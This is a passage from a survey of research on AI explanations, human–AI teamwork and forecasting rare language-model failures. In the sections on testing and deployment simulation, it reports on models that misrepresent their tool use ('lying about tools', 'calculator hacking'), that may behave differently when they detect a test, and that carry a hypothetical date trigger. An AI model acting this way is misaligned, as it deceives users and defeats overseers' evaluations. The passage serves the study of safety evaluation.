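The biased predictions hurt far more than the standard ones helped, and the heatmaps made little difference to either effect. Jabbour and colleagues estimate that heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to biased predictions (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps could therefore have prevented more than half of the harm or slightly increased it, but the trial is strong evidence that they didn't prevent all of it.

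Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A coloured patch over the ribs doesn't show that the model is using the patient's age. A counterfactual such as "the model would not have predicted pneumonia if this patient were 70" would have revealed the bias more directly, but the trial didn't test one. The trial also used written cases instead of patients on a ward, where clinicians could order another test.

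### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 74 studies. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the more accurate of the two did alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Giving people explanations made no clear difference, nor did showing them how confident the AI was.

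Vaccaro and co-authors' standard is demanding. In the diabetes experiment, people's accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5% when they saw the AI's suggestions, but this counts as a failure because the suggestions themselves were right 77.5% of the time. A hospital that must leave the decision with a doctor would care more about how much the suggestions improve the doctor's accuracy.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the same 74 studies and argue that most gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment had one session, about 30 tasks and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies had a condition in which people found out the right answer after each task.

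Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without this feedback. They measured performance by Hedges' g, which here is the difference between the combination and the better of the two alone, in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better. Under their statistical model, the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true average.

| Conditions | Number of results | Average g | 95% interval |
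|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results. The promising figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the factors that Vaccaro and co-authors had considered, and the direction of the effects didn't change. They still describe their evidence as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

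The idea is plausible because someone who sees the right answers can notice which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. But feedback is scarce in some of the settings where people most want explanations. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It could train loan officers on old cases with known outcomes, but these would include only people it had lent to.

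### Explanations and sources from a language model

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, whether or not the explanations are faithful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations and links to sources affect people.

Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw responses attributed to a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some responses contained only an answer, and others added an explanation, three links, or both. The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct. Participants were thus reading the kind of argument that a deliberately deceptive system might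 produce, though the researchers didn't set out to study deception.

The last column of the table is the average of people's accuracy on right and wrong answers.

| Response | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
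| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations alone raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase looks larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

When a response already had sources, adding an explanation raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points if the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points if it was wrong. On these figures, adding an explanation improves accuracy on average only if the model is right more than 57% of the time (8.7 / (6.5 + 8.7)). Current chatbots probably exceed that on most factual questions. But this calculation gives every mistake the same weight, and a wrong answer about a medicine can do much more harm than a right one does good.

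People rated responses with an explanation but no sources as almost equally well justified whether the answer was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51). When the answer was wrong, an explanation also reduced the share of people who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed the mistake, from 65.3% to 27.6%.

People clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it. Others found an answer more credible just because it had links. All the links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages. Links to invented or irrelevant pages could well increase overreliance among people who don't click.

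Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often with these explanations than with consistent ones or none. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from only three questions, which may also have been easier to get right.

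### Radiologists reading a model's reasoning

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so their participants had little knowledge to help them judge an explanation. Experts might judge explanations better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, using a short description and one or two scans per case.

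One group worked without a language model. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the unaided group, accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with the plain diagnosis, 2.5 points higher with the list and 12.2 points higher with the reasoning. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with the reasoning than with the plain diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

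This is one of the most encouraging results for explanations. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists being better able to spot the model's errors, which their own figures make doubtful. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when shown the reasoning and 30.6% when shown the plain output. When shown the list, they followed its top diagnosis in 80.0% of such cases. The reasoning therefore protected them much better than the list did, but no better than the plain output, which gave almost no explanation.

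Some of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it was asked to reason and in 15 when it was not. Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases where all three forms of output were equally right or wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning had no statistically significant effect. However, this comparison leaves out cases where help could have mattered most, and the reasoning still did better in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the output was correct.

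GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so radiologists could raise their scores just by agreeing with it more often, and the reasoning may have helped mainly by leading them to do so. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained errors, radiologists accepted the diagnosis in 94.0% of cases with the reasoning and 81.2% with the plain output. This greater acceptance helps those patients, but it would do harm with a model less accurate than its users.

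### Whether checking is easier than doing the task

Several researchers have suggested that the mere presence of an explanation makes people defer to an AI. Casolin and colleagues point out that this can't be the only effect, since explanations sometimes help. They favour an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit.

For instance, suppose a model is wrong in 20% of cases, checking its explanation would catch half of the errors, and avoiding an error is worth ten minutes of a person's time. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 minutes, or one minute. It makes sense to check an explanation if that takes 30 seconds and to skip it if that takes three minutes. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the person gains nothing from the explanation.

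Vasconcelos and co-authors tested this account in five studies. According to Casolin and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more when accurate decisions earned a higher reward.

Fok and Weld make the related argument that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because tracing the line is quicker than solving the maze and shows for certain whether the route works. Feature attributions rarely let a person verify the answer, because knowing that a model gave a lot of weight to an applicant's income, for example, doesn't show whether she will repay a loan.

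The results with sources fit this account well, since a reader can check a fact against a relevant page in a minute or so. The results with self-contradictory explanations also fit, since the reader only has to compare two sentences. A heatmap is quick to look at but doesn't show whether a diagnosis is right, which may be why heatmaps helped the clinicians so little.

In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues compared AI advice alone with advice explained by influential features, by examples, or by both. None of the explanations improved participants' reliance on the advice. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, although they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. An example can be easy to understand without showing that the model is right about the case at hand.

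Radiologists followed wrong answers far more often when they came with a list of five diagnoses than with step-by-step reasoning, even though the list was only slightly longer, at about 209 words compared with 189. The effort of checking explains this result less well. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of diagnoses makes doctors less likely to think of others. If so, an explanation can change which answers people consider, as well as how much effort they put into checking.

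Researchers could also make the theory fit any result by deciding afterwards that an explanation was hard to check. A fair test would measure how long checking takes, and how often it catches an error, before measuring people's decisions. Vasconcelos and co-authors came closest to this by directly varying the effort required and the rewards. The theory is the best available guide to which explanations are worth trying, but it doesn't yet predict how much any of them will help.

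### Testing counterfactual explanations on people

A counterfactual explanation is unusually easy to check for anyone with access to the model, but the check only shows how the model behaves. A doctor who confirms that a blood pressure of 110 would have changed a prediction of heart disease learns something about the decision boundary, but not whether the prediction for her patient is right. If Fok and Weld's argument is right, counterfactuals should improve people's understanding of a model more than the accuracy of their decisions.

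For years, hardly any researchers tested explanations on people. By 2021, they had proposed at least 100 methods for producing counterfactual explanations. Of 117 papers on the subject, 36 included an experiment with people, but only 25 (21% of the total) tested a particular method, and seven compared one method with another. Many of the experiments had few participants or used unsuitable statistics.

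The early experiments cast doubt on the common assumption that a good counterfactual changes as few features as possible. Förster and co-authors found in 2020 that people preferred counterfactuals with two or three changes to those with only one. Loan applicants, for example, might prefer raising both income and savings a little to raising one of them a lot. A method that minimises the number of changes would never suggest this if one larger change were enough.

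People often feel that they understand a model even when they can't predict its behaviour well. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment with contrastive rules, which explain why a system gave one piece of advice and not another. People who saw the rules reported understanding the system better than people who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting what it would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. Volunteers who tried to predict GPT-4's answers from its explanations showed a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

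*Features of Explainability* describes another experiment, in which some questions asked people to predict a system's recommendation from the input and others asked whether a given change to the input would alter the recommendation. People took longer over the questions about changes, found them harder and made more mistakes. Those questions are about the decision boundary, and counterfactual explanations should help people answer them. The boundary may be harder to reason about than the designers of these explanations assume.

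Results with images are mixed. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME and another attribution method.

*Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) reports a less favourable result from an experiment in which people predicted an image classifier's output. Those who saw counterfactual images did 0.28 standard deviations better than those who saw no explanation, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction or in their understanding of which features mattered.

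The two experiments' results are compatible because one compared counterfactuals with other explanations and the other compared them with no explanation. Counterfactual images could therefore be better than the attributions and still add little. The 118 participants' trust ratings aren't evidence of success on their own, because they don't measure whether people trusted the model more when it was right.

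People's satisfaction with an explanation seems to depend on whether they believe its advice. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether a person could carry out the changes) and trust (whether they believed the changes would produce the desired outcome). Completeness mattered somewhat and complexity mattered little, which again suggests that the shortest explanation isn't always the best.

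Researchers have begun to automate such ratings. Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, trained language models on ratings by the same group of people to predict how people would judge new explanations. This would make it much easier to find counterfactuals that people like. The predicted ratings can't show whether the counterfactuals work, because the raters gave opinions without acting on the advice.

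A more useful experiment for loan applicants would give people a refused application and let them choose what to change, within a limit on total effort. The researchers would then run the model on the changed applications and compare how many were approved when people had a counterfactual explanation and when they did not. They could also run a retrained model on the same applications, since counterfactuals often fail after retraining.

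## Forecasting how often a model will fail

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will give wrong or harmful answers, including kinds of failure that have never appeared in testing. An explanation of one answer or a certificate for one input can't show how often the model will fail, because the failure rate depends on all the inputs people will enter.

### What a clean test shows

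If a model fails in a share p of uses, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, this bound is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering it to one failure in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

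The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a test with no failures is weak evidence of that. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, yet it would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

Even this modest guarantee assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of the same ten questions provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests. The guarantee also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it.

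### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Recording only whether each test passed leaves out how likely the model was to fail. A language model's responses vary at random, so a query it refused in testing might get a harmful answer one time in a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that no test has produced. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

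The researchers first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response shows a given behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, a single run is enough, because the model assigns a probability to every token. If many different responses would count, the researchers have to sample repeatedly and measure the share that show the behaviour.

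They then convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a trend in the scores can never produce a probability above 100%. Next, they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of queries that score at least ψ) = a · ψ + b

Finally, they extend the line to find the score that only one query in n should reach, where n is the number of queries the developer expects after release. Converting that score back gives a forecast for the riskiest query.

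In this invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 queries. For simplicity, the line goes through two points instead of ten.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | −2.22 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | −1.93 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | −1.64 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | −1.36 | Forecast |

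Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.29 to the score. Extrapolating the probabilities directly would have given 1%, 10%, 100% and then an impossible 1,000%.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, shows that the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns, and the line matches one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern by analogy with how language models' errors shrink during training. The analogy is loose, so the main support for the line must be its forecasting accuracy.

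They tested it on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000 later ones, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across four models and many combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value.

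A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as a success even if the true probability were 0.1% or 10%. The average error across those combinations was a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale, so some misses must have been very large. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was below 2 percentage points.

The researchers compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline's average error was a factor of about 250. It underestimated the riskiest query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk. Underestimates are more dangerous because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

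The gap was much wider when the researchers forecast what share of queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, such as 50%. On average, the line's forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 and the bell curve's by a factor of several thousand. Most queries are harmless, and a curve that fits them well can fit the few dangerous ones very badly.

The line did less well relative to the baseline in some of the cases where a developer would most need it. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The line's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But when no instructions in the test had made the model more than 50% likely to choose the bad action, the average error was 14 points for the line and 18 for the baseline.

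Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If each of n queries has its own elicitation probability pᵢ and the model answers each query once, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. A developer who looked only for individually dangerous queries would find none.

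### When users change what they ask

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, with the same kinds of query in the same proportions. Their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale against the true risk.

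Users who adapt their queries violate the assumption. In the invented example, only one query in 100,000 has a 2% chance of producing the behaviour. A user who finds that query and sends it 150 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The user can also improve the query or post it online, and such queries will then be much more common than the test suggested. Jones and colleagues propose refitting the line to recent queries after release, which would help with gradual changes but might be too slow for a sudden attack.

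Inputs can also change without anyone attacking the model. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate could be practically zero in any sample of today's conversations and very high a few years later.

Other researchers have looked for ways to measure small probabilities with less computation. Importance sampling draws examples from a source in which failures are common, then corrects for the difference in probability. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the released model, but one in ten under a variant without safety training. A thousand responses from the variant would include about 100 harmful ones. Weighting each of these by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.00001, and dividing the total by 1,000 gives one in a million.

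*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies importance sampling over inputs in small language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful response to a given query. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safety-trained variant of itself. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, they needed 30 times fewer responses than with ordinary sampling. These methods reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability of rare events, but a developer still has to know what people will ask.

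### Forecasting a limit on robustness

In the extreme case, an attacker alters every input. Researchers can measure how often an image classifier still answers correctly under a particular attack, then forecast how much that figure would rise with more computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the verification competition.

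The study examined adversarial training, in which an attack searches for the small alteration to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. Each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search took ten steps per image, so training needed about nine times as much computation as usual.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula for how the error falls as resources grow:

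loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so E is the loss that remains however large the network and its training set become. B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are. Even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts at most about 90% accuracy under attack.

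Their best network reached 74% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, about 3 points above the previous record. Training it took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so 74% is an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy. The verification competition's certified accuracy of 35.5% is a lower limit on the robust accuracy of a different network, for the same size of change.

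Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is also around 90%. The attack had changed about one image in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted. For instance, one picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to them. Such an image isn't an adversarial example by Freiesleben's criterion, because a network that stops answering "horse" may be right. To get a perfect score on this test, a network would have to keep giving labels that people would reject.

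Both estimates are 90%, but they support different claims. The mislabelled images limit the score of any classifier that labels pictures as people do. The limit comes from a small study and may vary with the network under attack, since earlier research found that attacks on robust networks fool people more than attacks on ordinary ones. The plateau in the scaling law applies only to one way of training one family of networks. It is also an extrapolation from networks that scored in the low 70s to training runs that need about a billion times as much computation.

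A better training method would have its own formula and perhaps a higher plateau, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for new algorithms and designs. Their more dependable finding is that enlarging the networks of 2024 was not a realistic way to close the gap. They also recommend attacks that produce only images that still match their labels.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Most chatbot users aren't attackers, and a developer with an earlier model already has a large sample of what users ask. OpenAI researchers described evaluations based on such data in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

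The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. Another model grades these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that shows each kind is the forecast. After the release, the grading model also labels the new model's real conversations.

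This approach makes the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly identified nearly 99% or more of the conversations from each set of conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean result on those tests may be poor evidence of how it behaves in real use.

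OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
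|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. The forecast rate of this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. For lying about tools, the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple, which nobody could have predicted from the old model's rate.

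Over all 20 categories, however, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation had the lower error in 11 categories, but its average error was no lower. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that the forecasts would do better, and they report that the data don't support it. They had revised the forecasts to use a more realistic simulation after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at its actual rates. The original forecasts, made before the release, didn't beat the GPT-5.2 rates either.

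Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×. This comparison favours the simulation, because selecting those categories afterwards guarantees that the old rate was wrong by at least 1.5×. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so a developer needs to know whether to believe the simulation when it forecasts a large change. On the published, rounded rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5× in 8 categories and was closer than the old rate in only 4 of them.

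The correlation between forecast and actual rates, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases, is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, whichever model is running. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, compared with about 0.87 for the old model's rates alone.

The evidence is stronger that the simulation can predict whether a rate will rise or fall. The researchers compared simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both would partly cancel. Across three releases, this method predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models fail, were correct in 16.

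Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the model's tools worked. When Williams and colleagues removed this source of error from the calculation, the worst remaining forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of only about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't control what users will ask. Tools are hard to simulate because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The team therefore had another language model imitate the tools' replies. When this model had access to the original conversation and code, its imitations became so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

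OpenAI now publishes such forecasts when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 responses from the largest GPT-5.6 model would break OpenAI's harassment rules, and that sexual content violations would rise by 40% from a low level. It reports a median error of 1.2×, but that figure is for a simulation of GPT-5.5 reproducing GPT-5.5's known rates, not for forecasts of a new model. OpenAI admits it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A forecast is much less useful to outsiders if the developer can't later show whether it was right.

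### Failures too rare to simulate

The rule for clean tests also applies to simulations. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If none of 200,000 simulated responses shows a behaviour, the behaviour could still occur up to 15 times in every million responses, and popular models answer far more than a million messages a day.

Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of is even harder. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 responses for new kinds and found none, which they take to rule out rates above about 0.003%. That bound is nearly seven times the 0.0004% (3/700,000) that would apply if a single occurrence were enough for detection. It is higher because they assumed that their automated search would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for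 up to ten unknown kinds. The evidence that the search works is limited, mainly to one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, that it would have found in an earlier model.

The same graders assess conversations from before and after release, so if they fail to recognise a subtle deception, they will miss it in both sets and the forecast will still appear accurate. Some graders also depend on the model's written reasoning to show what it was doing, and future models may reason less openly.

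Outsiders can't repeat the checks because the conversations are private, but they could run the same kind of simulation on the public WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates.

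These forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, at least in ordinary conversation. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use and longer tasks, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat contains few such tasks, and two thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages.

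## Predicting which inputs a model will fail on

A failure rate, whether measured or extrapolated, does not show which answers will be wrong. If a language model gets 20% of a bank's customer questions wrong, the bank still has to decide whether to let the model answer the next one. To decide, the bank needs a prediction about that particular question before anyone acts on the answer.

### Scoring a prediction

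Suppose a bank's AI model has answered 400 questions and got 320 right. Someone who knows only this average can give every new question an 80% chance of success. These predictions are calibrated, meaning that things given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, but they don't help the bank choose which questions to pass to its staff. A more useful predictor would look at each question and separate the safer ones from the riskier ones.

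| Predicted chance of success | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| 35% | 100 | 35 | 65 |

These predictions are also calibrated, but they rank the questions too. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Karvonen and colleagues used for predictions about edited prompts. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Predicting 80% every time ties every pair and scores 0.5. The predictor in the table orders 18,525 of the 25,600 pairs correctly and ties 6,550, so it scores 0.85.

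AUROC doesn't measure calibration. If the predictor halved all its predicted success rates, its AUROC would still be 0.85, but the bank would think the model had less than an even chance on questions it nearly always gets right. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, would rise from 0 to 0.40.

With the original figures, the bank could let the model answer only the 300 safer questions and have staff answer the other 100. The model's error rate would then be 5% instead of 20%.

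### Predicting from a question's wording

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should measure how predictable a model's failures are, alongside its accuracy. A self-driving car that detects every pedestrian by day but often misses them at night can be safer than one that misses fewer pedestrians but at unpredictable times, because a person can take over at night.

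One benchmark uses the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. It includes 12 simple predictors trained for each model. Each predictor turns a question's text into a list of numbers and learns from past results which lists tend to go with failure. The predictors don't use the model's answer, so a user could avoid running the model on questions it is likely to get wrong.

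A model that failed every time would be perfectly predictable, so the benchmark scores each model together with its predictor. One of the main scores is the share of questions the pair can accept while keeping errors below a limit. The bank's invented predictor could accept 75% of questions with a 5% limit.

The real predictors did much worse. Most of the 492 pairs performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The top pairs could accept a good share of questions if users tolerated 20% errors, but that limit is not hard to meet when the best model is already right 75% of the time. The share fell sharply at a 10% limit, and at limits stricter than 5% the pairs could accept almost no questions.

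The shares were lower again on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks the predictors had not trained on, and the pairs that did best there were different from those that did best on MMLU-Pro. A predictor's record on familiar questions is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work on new ones.

### Rating what a question demands

A model's failures may be easier to predict from what a question demands than from how it is worded. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe these demands using 18 rubrics that rate a question from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, a well-known psychology test asks where Sally will look for her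 marble after she leaves it in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. This question might rate 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings averaged 0.86 on an index of agreement with the consensus of five people, where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher.

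Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the version of the study published in *Nature* under the same title, show how this works for a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights. The model's ability scores were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, have demands of only 2, 1 and 0, in that order, and the model got 90.5% of them right. On a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5, it got 13.3%. It got 59.1% on GPQA and 61.8% on a second, easier set of olympiad problems, even though GPQA has lower reasoning demands. Reasoning demands alone don't explain this result, but GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

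Rating the demands of a question gives a kind of counterfactual explanation, such as "the model would probably have succeeded if the question had needed less chemistry". Zhou and colleagues call their explanations causal, but the evidence does not establish this, because a rating can predict failure without causing it. A direct test would be to lower one demand of a question, keep the others fixed and run the model again.

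The researchers trained a separate predictor of each model's success on individual questions, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared them with two predictors that used the question's text. The table shows the average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate models.

| What the predictor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
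| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text, through a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Text, as an average of word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on demand ratings had little advantage on familiar tasks but a much larger one on unfamiliar tasks. They also stayed well calibrated, with an average error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks, while the fine-tuned model's calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.12.

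The scores on familiar tasks probably make prediction look easier than it is. GPT-4o got 99% of the date arithmetic questions right and 27% of the chemistry questions, so a predictor can score well just by recognising chemistry questions. This may be why predictors based on word meanings scored 0.81 here, when similar methods did little better than guessing within MMLU-Pro. It would also explain why they fell below 0.5 on new benchmarks, where the words they had learned to associate with failure no longer signalled it. Predictors should be expected to do worse than the table suggests on questions of similar difficulty.

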